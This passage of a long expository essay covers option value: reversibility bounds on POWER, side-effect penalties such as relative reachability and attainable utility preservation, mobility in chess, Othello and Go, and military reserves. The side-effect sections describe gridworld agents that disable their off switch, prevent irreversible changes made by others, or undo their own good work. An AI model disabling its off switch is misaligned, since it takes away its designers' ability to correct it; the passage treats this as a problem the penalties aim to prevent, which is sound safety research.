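If an agent can undo a step, it can't have lost much by taking it. Turner and colleagues make this exact. Suppose an agent can certainly get from state s to state s′ in one step, and back in one step. If all rewards lie between b and c, and γ is the discount factor, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

An agent in the worse of the two states can move to the better one in one step and then continue as if it had started there. It loses at most c − b on that step, which counts for only 1 − γ of the total.

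Suppose a railway station has 99 trains, each to a different town where the agent will then stay, and a waiting room whose only exit leads back to the station. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, POWER is about 0.99 in the station and 0.94 in the waiting room, a gap of 0.05 where the limit is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is about 0.005 and the limit is 0.01. A patient agent therefore has nearly as much POWER in the waiting room, with its one exit, as in the station, with its hundred. If the waiting-room door locks behind the agent, its POWER there is 0.5 however patient it is.

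A single move can take many moves to undo. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where one push takes at least 17 moves to undo. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a limit on how much such a move can matter. If two states can each be reached from the other within k steps, then for any given goal, their attainable values differ by at most 1 − γᵏ of the most reward any agent could collect, where γ is the discount factor. For 17 moves, this limit is 16% when γ is 0.99 and under 2% when γ is 0.999.

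These limits don't show how much POWER either state has, and they hold for the two cells as well as for the hotel. They are also weak when going back is unpleasant. If returning could bring a reward of −9 and the best reward is 1, the range is 10, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the limit on the gap in POWER rises to 1.

### Penalising lost states

Designers of artificial agents became interested in reversibility because a reward function usually leaves things out. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent that is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and has a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the agent breaks it. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty for such actions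 from the task reward. The agent can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it won't break the vase to save a few seconds.

Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state x with a baseline state b:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent is already in s, less if s is far away, and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, and gains don't offset losses.

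Suppose a shelf holds three vases, each whole or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for the share of these it can no longer reach. If we ignore how far away each arrangement is, breaking one vase rules out four of them, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking all three rules out seven, for a penalty of 7/8. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could get back to where it started, so the penalty was the same for one broken vase as for three, and an agent that had broken one had no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability improves on this, but each further vase adds half as much penalty as the last, so on a shelf of a hundred, breaking the later ones would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value.

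They tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocked the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. An agent with no penalty took the short route. So did an agent penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline, because either push left the agent on the far side of the box and unable to return exactly to that state. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

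A penalty on lost empowerment would not have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, destroying the vase. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, because it would have lost some states and gained as many others.

The agent's incentives depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the state the agent started in, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. In a simulated restaurant, such an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. One such agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without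 the agent.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it avoided both mistakes. It needs a forecast of delayed effects, since a vase placed on a moving belt may break later but is still whole one step after the action. It also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

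### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Stepwise inaction came from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who built on the first version of relative reachability and replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable value for extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

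penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where λ sets how cautious it is and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The designers hope that an agent that keeps the ability to pursue many random goals will also keep the ability to pursue the goal they should have given it.

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in its ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Gains are included because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds, and the table shows which agents behaved as intended. They tested relative reachability with the baseline in which the agent never acts.

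| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, one step ahead | AUP, nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a crate without wedging it in a corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the off switch alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Save a vase and not put it back | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let a moving pallet pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

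Relative reachability failed twice because of its baseline and because it ignored gains. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test with their choices. The one-step version of AUP failed for a different reason. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with their discount factor of 0.996. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on its next move, so the effect of disabling it is 1 in a one-step comparison, but 250 when compared with actually being switched off.

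Keeping other goals attainable can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In these gridworlds, reaching the target ended the run and left no goal attainable, so with λ above 1 the agent never went to the target.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. In a task where cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the ordinary agent's side effects. AUP worked well with a single random extra goal, perhaps because attainable values rise and fall together across many goals. That would support averaging over goals, as POWER does. But four or eight extra goals did not improve on one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

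*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later restated the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only after it has started to act. Until then, the agent should do as well as it can on average over the plausible goals. The agent is in the same position as Kreps's diner, who picks a menu before she knows her taste. This approach also treats learning a skill more sensibly than AUP does, because a skill that helps with most plausible goals counts in the agent's favour instead of being penalised as a change.

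Recent work on language-model agents has kept AUP's formula more than its aim of measuring options. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also sum differences from a cautious default, but they compare scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, instead of attainable values. Their penalty therefore measures options only if an overseer's scores do. They also adjust λ during use, because AUP had no principled way to set it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as an early treatment of agents making changes that nobody requested, and notes that researchers have mostly raised this question about language-model agents in testing rather than training.

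### Learning what can't be undone

Both penalties require a lot of computation, and the exact form of relative reachability covers every pair of states. Grinsztajn and colleagues looked for a method that needs less. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the agent's highest probability of getting back to where it was, across all the ways it could behave. To estimate this, they trained a neural network to guess which of two observations came first. If two observations always come in the same order, like a whole vase and then a broken one, something irreversible probably happened between them.

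They tested the idea in a simulated garden where walking on the grass ruined it. An agent barred from actions the network classified as irreversible learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, even during training. In Sokoban, where a badly placed box can make a level impossible, they penalized such actions instead of banning them, and the agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels reliably. A ban would suit Sokoban badly, because getting a box onto its target sometimes requires pushing it against a wall, which can't be undone. The network estimates only whether a step can be undone, so it would classify both learning to read and breaking a vase as irreversible.

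The order of events can also mislead. An agent that always visits the bank before the baker will make that trip look irreversible, so Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on agents whose behaviour is varied and changing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) identifies a harder problem. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach and lies still looks the same from one moment to the next, but so does an object resting safely on the table, so the order of events can't distinguish the two.

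*Learning to Undo* (2025) instead records how often an agent actually returns to a state within a set number of steps, though an agent that never tries to return would score low even where returning is easy. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier on states labelled as reversible or not, which the agent uses to decide when to ask for outside help.

Shaik and Venkataraman also measured how irreversibility affects the agent itself. They trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table, with nobody putting things back between attempts. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but no run ended with the object out of reach. The difference therefore came from the arm being unable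 to recover fallen objects, not from the task being harder.

### Whose options?

The robot arm loses its own options when an object falls. The vase matters to its owner, but the agent that breaks it may have no use for vases. Relative reachability and AUP protect the owner only indirectly, by preserving what the agent could do. This works for the vase because an agent that can't restore it has lost options too.

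Penalties on lost reachable states and on changes in attainable values fail when the agent keeps an option that someone else loses. Suppose a household robot locks the study and holds the only key. It can unlock the door whenever it likes, so it has lost no reachable states, and if it is patient, its attainable values have hardly changed. Both penalties are close to zero, even though the owner can't unlock the door to her study.

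The restaurant and off-switch examples both show that preserving some options can take away others. Keeping the sushi whole deprived the customer of dinner, and an agent that disables its off switch preserves its own future but prevents its designers from correcting it. AUP addresses the off-switch problem by penalising gains, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that this penalty can also discourage changes that people want.

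Designers could measure other people's options directly. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier method that preserves another agent's attainable value, which would account for the locked study. But the method needs a model of what the other agent wants or can do, which AUP was meant to avoid. It also doesn't specify whose options to include. If one housemate wants to be free to rearrange the living room and another wants to be sure of finding it as she left it, no penalty can preserve both options.

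## Why does having more moves predict winning in board games?

The rules of a board game define every legal move, so it is easy to see which player has more options. A player's mobility is the number of legal moves she has. Chess and Othello programs have long used mobility to judge who is winning, so board games offer a practical test of whether keeping many futures open helps an agent get what it wants.

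A chess program cannot play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, because there are too many. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that there are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, based on about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side. A program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose moves leading to high scores and its opponent will choose moves leading to low ones.

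### Counting moves in chess

As an illustration, Shannon gave each piece a value: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. White's lead in material is the total for White's pieces minus the total for Black's, and the whole position then scores

lead in material − 0.5 × (White's weak pawns − Black's) + 0.1 × (White's mobility − Black's).

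In Shannon's formula for scoring chess positions, each legal move is worth 0.1 and each pawn 1, so ten extra moves make up for a missing pawn. Shannon called the 0.1 a rough estimate and warned that principles like this hold only statistically.

A count of legal moves gives a brilliant move and a blunder equal weight, but it gives some idea of how likely a player is to have a good move. Suppose each legal move has a 20% chance of being safe, independently of the others. A player with two moves then has at least one safe move 36% of the time, a player with ten moves 89% of the time, and a player with thirty moves 99.9% of the time. Counting moves is also much quicker than playing out each one to see where it leads.

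Eliot Slater checked the idea against real games in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950). In 78 games that ended with a winner by the fortieth move, the winners had more moves on average than the losers, and their lead grew as the games went on. Slater also studied 380 tournament games in which neither side was ahead in pieces at the twentieth move. He scored White's results as wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, and scaled White's lead in mobility, M, to lie between −1 and 1. The results came close to a straight line:

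White's score = 0.086 + 1.658M

A mobility lead of 0.1 on this scale predicts a score of about 0.25, close to the 0.27 that White scored when a pawn ahead. Mobility was a useful predictor because only 98 of 350 master games had a lead in material by the twentieth move.

Slater also tried to sort games into wins, draws and losses. If confusing a win with a loss counts as two error points and any other sorting error counts as one, random sorting produces 89 points per hundred games. Sorting by mobility at the twentieth move reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater thought this rather inefficient. But no formula could have come close to zero, because the players' later mistakes also changed results, at a rate of about 40 points per hundred in games annotated by the world champion Alexander Alekhine.

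These figures don't show that extra moves cause wins. A stronger player may gain mobility but also win for other reasons, and mobility is hard to separate from other advantages. Slater found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, which he measured by how many squares in the enemy half a player can deny to the opponent. Mobility is also related to material. In *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, Clune (2007) had a program sample chess positions and estimate how much each piece adds to its owner's lead in moves. Queens added the most, then rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. This is the usual order of their values, so a player who counts material is already counting mobility to some extent.

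### Running out of safe moves in Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

Beginners at Othello often try to take as many discs as possible on every move. This fails because the opponent can turn the discs back, and because a player needs enemy discs to trap, so someone who owns nearly the whole board has few moves. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Paul Rosenbloom, 1982) describes a program called IAGO. In one game, IAGO had 2 discs after 30 moves and its opponent had 32. IAGO kept leaving the opponent with few moves, most of them bad, and won 51–13.

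In Othello, bad moves usually involve the corners. A disc in a corner can never change colour, and it helps to secure the discs beside it. A player who moves diagonally next to an empty corner usually lets the opponent take it, so both players avoid those squares while they have other moves. The player who runs out of safe moves first has to give up a corner. In another of IAGO's games, every move open to its opponent after move 32 gave up a corner, and IAGO won 60–3.

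A player can also win by leaving the opponent with no moves. An early version of IAGO, which mainly added up values for the squares it held, lost 43–21 to the world champion Hiroshi Inoue, who made six moves in a row near the end while IAGO had none. A player can hold few discs and still be short of moves. Rosenbloom shows a position where Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which give White a corner.

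If IAGO had p moves and its opponent had o, the later version scored current mobility as

1000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2),

counting squares open to only one player twice as heavily as squares open to both. Leading by 4 moves to 1 earns about 430 points, while leading by 15 to 11 earns only about 140. This fits the calculation for safe moves, where the first few moves mattered most. IAGO also estimated future mobility, for instance by counting enemy discs next to empty squares. In one championship game that Rosenbloom analysed, a peak in this potential mobility came before every lead in legal moves.

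Counting moves took most of the time IAGO spent evaluating each position, but Rosenbloom kept the count because he considered mobility the main concern of the middle game. The formula still gave much more weight to secure edges and corners. IAGO used a lead in mobility to win the edges rather than preserving the lead.

Counting moves failed badly in IAGO's game against a program called Aldaron. IAGO had eleven legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Its evaluation had been favourable until two moves earlier, then dropped sharply. IAGO won only because Aldaron made a mistake at move 59.

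Klyubin and colleagues cite Othello when they present empowerment as generalised mobility. Later programs kept mobility but measured it differently. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes Logistello, which beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997. Buro explains that a player with fewer moves than the opponent is more likely to lose a corner soon. Logistello at first used a handful of features with hand-chosen weights. Its final version evaluated patterns of discs along lines and in corners, using about 1.2 million weights fitted to millions of positions. The patterns along lines capture mobility without a separate count. Simpler programs still count moves directly, including the one that *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) uses to grade Othello moves by humans and language models.

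### Games a program has never seen

Mobility might predict winning in chess and Othello only because it suits those particular games. General game playing offers a broader test, because the program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to work out how to play. Clune's method estimates three things about a position: what the players would score, how large a lead in moves one of them has, and how likely the game is to end soon. The lead in moves matters less as the end approaches.

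Clune tested the method against a program that looked ahead in the same way but scored every position as if the game had ended there. The table's third column gives mobility's share of the score for positions where the game will continue.

| Game | Average score (baseline's score) | Weight on mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 (0) | All |
| Cylinder checkers | 59 (41) | About two thirds |
| Racetrack corridor | 100 (10) | About a quarter |
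| Othello | 75 (25) | None |
| Chinese checkers | 42 (30) | None |

The method also won where it ignored mobility, so we can't tell from these results how much mobility contributed. The baseline was also very weak at chess, where most positions would count the same if the game stopped. The method predicted mobility from simple features such as piece counts, and it found no reliable predictor for Othello, although mobility is important there.

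*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) tested mobility on its own in 695 games. Each program used a single rule to score positions, looked two moves ahead, and played against programs with other rules.

| Rule | Average win rate | Games where it was the sole best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer more pieces | 62.1% | 181 |
| Prefer more moves | 57.8% | 65 |
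| Score every position the same | 48.5% | 0 |
| Prefer fewer moves | 43.6% | 13 |

Preferring more moves therefore helps on average, but less than preferring more pieces. In 13 games, preferring fewer moves was better than every other rule. This would make sense in a game where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, for example, since more pieces usually means more moves.

Stephenson and colleagues then trained a model to pick a playing rule for each game from a description of how the game works. Its choices would win 71% of the time on average, compared with 62% for always preferring more pieces. So whether mobility is a good guide depends on the game's rules, and a program can partly predict this before playing.

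### Unspent advantages in Go

Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. Counting legal moves helps little, because both players can play on almost every empty point. But Go players have their own words for advantages they can use later.

In Go, influence is the effect that stones have on the open areas around them. A wall of stones facing the centre may not surround any territory yet, but it will help its owner in any fight that starts nearby. Thickness is the strength of a group with no weak points to attack. A player with a thick wall usually does better to chase enemy stones towards it than to fence off a small area beside it, which gains little from the wall's strength.

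In Go, aji, a Japanese word for taste, means the possibilities that remain in a position, often in stones that look lost. Suppose Black has trapped three white stones in a corner. White can't save them, but could use them either to break into Black's territory on one side or to rescue a weak group on the other. If White tries one now, Black's reply will rule out the other. If White waits, it may become clear later in the game which is worth more. Black can remove both threats by capturing the stones, but that takes a move.

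White is like a firm that can delay an investment but may lose the opportunity to a rival. The two uses matter because each would gain something, so this judgement concerns the quality of a few moves rather than their number.

### When more moves don't help

In chess, a player is in zugzwang when she would be safe if she could pass, but every legal move makes her position worse. In one well-known example, each side has a king and one pawn. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other pawn. In the middle of the board, whichever side has to move has five legal moves, and all five lose the pawn and then the game. Both sides have the same number of moves, so counting them can't show who is losing.

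A player in zugzwang would do better to pass, but the rules force her to move. This is consistent with the principle that adding options never makes the best option worse, because her problem is a missing option. Shannon used the same point to prove that White could always at least draw if chess players could pass. Either White has a winning first move, or White passes and leaves Black with the mirror image of the position, where Black has no winning move either. Go players can pass, so they can leave alone an area where whoever moves first would lose stones.

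Reducing the opponent's mobility can also go too far. A chess player with no legal move loses if her king is under attack, but otherwise the game is a draw by stalemate. Someone with a queen against a lone king can therefore turn a win into a draw by leaving the king no legal move without attacking it. In ordinary checkers, a player who can't move loses, while in Othello she only misses a turn.

Move counts are also unreliable during exchanges and forced sequences. A player may sacrifice a piece, and the moves that go with it, to start a series of checks that ends in checkmate. Shannon therefore recommended applying the formula only to quiet positions and calculating forced sequences move by move. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) found that players have about 30 legal moves on average, but a small cluster of positions has around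 5, mostly when a player is in check. The attacker may also have little real choice, because only one move keeps the attack going.

Chacoma and Billoni measured how much a choice matters by the gap between the best move and the second best, using scores from the chess program Stockfish. In one position, White's three best moves all scored between 0.35 and 0.37 pawns, so it hardly mattered which White chose. Later in the same game, one move won Black's queen and scored 2.96 pawns, while the next best scored −4.11. In games between strong players, the average gap grew for about the first forty moves. It then began to shrink for the players who went on to lose, because a losing player may still have many legal moves but none that would save the game.

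### Having moves and denying them

Shannon's formula subtracts Black's moves from White's and multiplies the difference by 0.1, so a program using it gains as much by taking a move from its opponent as by gaining one itself. If White has 35 moves and Black has 30, the mobility term is 0.5, the same as if White had 10 and Black had 5. IAGO's formula would score the second position almost four times as high, even though White has 25 fewer moves. Maximizing either score is therefore very different from keeping as many futures open as possible.

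Slater went further and defined checkmate as reducing the opponent's freedom to zero. Rewards for learning programs can also combine winning with having more moves. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) proposes rewarding a win by the winner's average number of available moves divided by the loser's.

Combining the two makes sense in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it means we can't tell how much of these formulas' success comes from having options and how much from restricting the opponent. Restricting the opponent is power over another agent, and outside games an agent can have that power without having many options itself.

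### What trained networks learn

People wrote mobility into the formulas of Shannon and IAGO. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a mobility term or any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in its neural network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. These concepts included the mobility score used by Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish.

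Linear probes are simple formulas that try to predict a concept from the activity inside a network. They predicted many concepts more accurately from the activity inside AlphaZero's network than from the raw board position, which suggests that the network had computed something related to those concepts. When combinations of concepts were used to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions, material was the main predictor early in training. Mobility and king safety became important only relatively late.

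A program can learn evaluations that track mobility without anyone telling it that mobility matters. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. AlphaZero might instead respond to threats and control of space, for instance, which tend to go with mobility.

According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish evaluated positions mainly with a hand-written formula from 2008 until 2020, when version 12 made a neural network the main method. Like Logistello, the network has many fitted weights, so it can distinguish useful moves from useless ones in ways that a single count can't. The change shows that counting moves is a crude way to judge a position, but it doesn't show that mobility is unimportant.

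### A substitute for foresight

Shannon imagined a chess game between two players with unlimited intelligence. They would look at the board, and either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. Mobility wouldn't matter to them, because they would already know how every line of play ends.

IAGO worked on the same principle. From about move 46 of 60, it could search to the end of the game, so it stopped using mobility and chose moves by their final result. Mobility is useful earlier because the program can't search far enough to find which moves will win. The government planning the dam was in a similar position, because it had a clear goal but couldn't predict what the river would do.

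Board games are therefore good evidence that options help an agent with a fixed goal, limited foresight and an opponent. They don't show that winning players value options for their own sake, since IAGO gave up moves for corners and chess players give them up for checkmate. Slater speculated that a lead in mobility would be decisive in many other games, "from draughts to war". The tests on 695 games support only the weaker claim that such a lead usually helps in games where the rules fix what each side can do.

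## Why do armies keep reserves and freedom of action?

Military writers have thought a great deal about running out of options, mainly in terms of freedom of action and reserves (troops a commander keeps out of the fighting for later use). Nobody can count a general's options the way a chess program counts legal moves, because no rulebook lists them.

### Freedom of action

In *The Principles of War* (1920), Ferdinand Foch takes from the ancient Greek writer Xenophon the idea that the art of war is the art of keeping one's freedom of action. The book collects lectures he gave at the French staff college years before he commanded the Allied armies in 1918.

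Foch uses "freedom of action" to mean a unit's ability to carry out its orders in spite of the enemy, which is narrower than having many choices. The separate parts of an army have to reach the same battlefield at the same time while an enemy tries to stop them, so Foch wants small detachments to find the enemy and hold him off while the main body moves. A corps with one well-guarded road has more freedom of action in this sense than a corps with five roads that the enemy can block.

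The French general André Beaufre, who commanded the French forces at Suez in 1956, described strategy as "a struggle for liberty of action" (translated by Shurkin, 2020, in *Grand Strategy Is Total*). Each side tries to keep its own freedom of action and deny it to the other. Taking options from the enemy therefore counts as much as gaining them, as in Shannon's formula for chess.

An army with superior weapons can still have less freedom of action than its enemy. Beaufre's *The Transformation of Strategy* explains that guerrillas attack whatever is unguarded, so the stronger army spreads out to protect everything. It can go almost anywhere, but most of its soldiers have to stay at their posts, while the guerrillas choose when and where to fight. Outsiders can also restrict an army. After the French bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet during the Algerian war, protests abroad made it harder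 for them to attack other rebel bases across the border.

The British writer Basil Liddell Hart, a friend of Beaufre's, advised attackers to advance along a line that threatens several objectives at once. He admired William Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864, which left the Confederates unsure whether Sherman was heading for Macon or Augusta. An attacker who advances this way can switch to whichever objective turns out to be weakly defended. Even if he chose his target at the outset, he gains because the defender doesn't know which it is and has to guard them all. Economists explain option value by what the option's owner will learn, but some of the value here comes from the enemy's uncertainty.

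Liddell Hart's advice was part of a broader theory, the "indirect approach", which favoured surprise and unsettling the enemy over head-on battle. The historian Michael Howard, another friend of Liddell Hart's, argued that brilliant manoeuvres couldn't defeat a stronger coalition that was determined to use its resources. Reid (2014), in *The Legacy of Liddell Hart*, finds the theory so vague that readers can interpret it however they want. "Freedom of action" can become just as vague. If it includes anything that helped the winner, then the winner always had more of it, and the principle can't explain why they won.

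### What a reserve is for

Foch borrows a comparison from the military writer Wilhelm Rüstow. A man who divides his income into four equal parts, for housing, clothing, food and entertainment, will always have too much for one and too little for another. A general who gives every part of the front a fixed share of his troops has the same problem. If he keeps some troops in reserve, he can decide later where to send them.

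Troops held in reserve must be free to deploy. Armchair General, a military history magazine, quotes an older American definition of a reserve as a force "withheld from action or uncommitted to a specific course of action". In the same magazine, Baillergeon and Sutherland (2006), in *Tactics 101*, warn against giving a unit its own mission and also calling it the reserve. A commander who does this counts one unit as two options but can use only one. Li (2025), in *BCT Armor Reserve*, describes an American exercise in which one armoured company served as the reserve for a brigade, and expects reserves to be critical in battles with heavy casualties against an enemy of similar strength.

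Foch disapproved of generals who used a reserve only to replace tired troops along the line. He wanted them to save it for one decisive attack. Napoleon told Marshal Gouvion Saint-Cyr that he avoided granting requests for help too easily. Late in the day, when the enemy was tired and had few troops left to send against him, Napoleon attacked with everything he had kept back. By then he also knew more about where the enemy's troops were.

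A reserve kept for this purpose has no value if it never fights. Foch quotes the German general Colmar von der Goltz, who called reserves "dead forces" unless they come into action. Von der Goltz added that a general might do without a reserve if he knew the enemy's exact strength and the enemy had fully deployed. Similarly, the government in the dam example has no reason to wait once it has nothing left to learn.

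### Clausewitz's objection

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz distinguishes tactics, the conduct of a single battle, from strategy, the use of battles to win a war. He says a reserve can serve to renew a fight with fresh troops or to deal with unforeseen events. He thinks the first use belongs only to tactics, but that the second can also arise in strategy, where a commander should hold back more forces the more uncertain he is.

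Clausewitz expected this uncertainty to shrink as the scale of events grew. Woods and hills can hide an enemy column until it attacks, but preparations for crossing a river become visible shortly beforehand, and the route of an invasion, he wrote, is usually in all the newspapers before anyone has fired a shot. A defeat also becomes harder to repair as more of the army takes part in it. Another corps can make up for one corps's defeat, but little is left to reverse the result if the main army loses the main battle. Clausewitz therefore thought a general should use every available soldier in the decisive battle, and he considered it absurd to save some for afterwards.

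Clausewitz's example is Prussia's war against Napoleon in 1806. Prussia left 20,000 men under Prince Eugene of Württemberg in the Mark, the region around Berlin, too far away to reach the fighting on the river Saale in time. It left another 25,000 in its eastern provinces, intending to prepare them for war later. From those positions, the 45,000 men could not affect the battles that decided the campaign, though Clausewitz doesn't show that they would have saved Prussia if they had been there.

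Foch and Clausewitz disagree less than this suggests, because both reject a reserve that sits out the main battle. Foch wants the commander to use the whole reserve to deliver the decisive attack. The harder problem is that a general may not know which battle will be decisive, or whether any will. Beaufre recalls that commanders in the First World War tried to decide the war by battle and got years of attrition in the trenches.

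### What the square law adds

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model that can test these arguments. Suppose armies of A and B soldiers fight until one is wiped out. Every soldier can aim at any enemy, and all of them are equally effective. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k measures how deadly each soldier's fire is. Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B gives −kAB on the right in both cases. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law.

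Suppose a general has 100 soldiers, sends 80 against an enemy force of 100 and keeps 20 in reserve. The enemy wins the first fight with √(100² − 80²) = 60 soldiers left, then beats the reserve and still has about 57. If the general had sent all 100 at once, the battle would have been a draw.

Holding back the 20 helped the enemy, because he could fight the army in two parts. Bonaparte tried to make his opponents fight this way. Foch repeats an account of a 1799 meeting at which General Moreau remarked that large numbers always beat small ones. Bonaparte agreed, and explained that when he had the smaller army, he attacked one wing of the enemy with all his forces and then another part, so that he had the larger number each time. By the square law, 100 soldiers lose to 120 who fight together. If the 120 come in two groups of 60, one after the other, the 100 beat both and have about 53 left.

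The square law leaves out fatigue, which is one of the main reasons for keeping a tactical reserve. Clausewitz imagines 1,000 men fighting 500, with another 500 on the smaller side waiting out of range. The 1,000 fire twice as many shots, but they stand closer together, so he supposes that shots at them hit twice as often. Each side loses 200 men. Both now have 800, but one side has 500 fresh men and the other has only tired ones. Clausewitz admits that crowding less than doubles the hits, so the side with the reserve would lose somewhat more men than the other, but he thinks experienced officers would usually prefer the fresh troops.

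The two calculations make different assumptions about losses. If a crowded army takes more hits in proportion to its size, both sides always lose soldiers at the same rate. The 80 would then reduce the enemy's 100 to 20, and the reserve of 20 would fight them to a draw even without being fresher. Under the square law, the reserve faces 60 enemies, and each fresh soldier would need to inflict losses nine times as fast as a tired one for a draw. So the case for renewing a fight with fresh troops depends heavily on how the armies shoot and how quickly they tire.

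### Two places to defend

In that example the general knew where the enemy was, so he learned nothing useful by waiting. Now suppose a defender with 90 soldiers must protect two sectors, and an enemy with 60 will attack one of them. Soldiers placed in a sector have to stay there, but a reserve can go to either. The enemy can't change targets once he has attacked.

| Defender's plan | Result where the enemy attacks |
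|---|---|
| 45 in each sector | Enemy wins with 40 left |
| 30 in each, with a reserve of 30 that arrives at once | Draw |
| The same reserve arrives when 15 of the first 30 remain | Enemy wins with 30 left |
| The same reserve arrives after the first 30 have fallen | Enemy wins with 42 left |
| The same reserve goes to the wrong sector | Enemy wins with 52 left |
| All 90 in the right sector from the start | Defender wins with 67 left |

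If a reserve arrives at once in the right place, 60 soldiers meet the attack instead of 45. If it arrives only after the first 30 have fallen, the defender does slightly worse than with no reserve.

The reserve's advantage comes entirely from information. A defender who has to guess where to send the 30 in reserve does no better than one who put 60 soldiers in one sector and 30 in the other from the start. If he knows the enemy's target in advance, he should put all 90 there. A reserve is worth having when he doesn't yet know the target but will find out in time to act. Holding soldiers back weakens him when he already knows where and when the decisive fight will be, because they could have been in it.

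Assuming instant arrival greatly favors the reserve. If it were true, the defender could leave both sectors empty, keep all 90 in reserve and win easily. Real armies put troops forward because reserves take time to move, and a small force may be able to delay a larger one until the reserves arrive. The square law doesn't account for the help such a force gets from a river or a fortress. An enemy may also attack one sector lightly to draw the reserve there, and then attack the other.

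### A corps that arrived too late

Foch's lectures describe a case from the Franco-Prussian War in which delay made a large force useless. On the evening of 4 August 1870, General de Failly's Fifth Corps had one division at Bitche, near the German frontier, and two around Sarreguemines, about eighteen miles away. He had orders to bring them together at Bitche. The next evening Marshal MacMahon, who commanded the French army in Alsace, told him to bring the whole corps to Reichshoffen as soon as possible.

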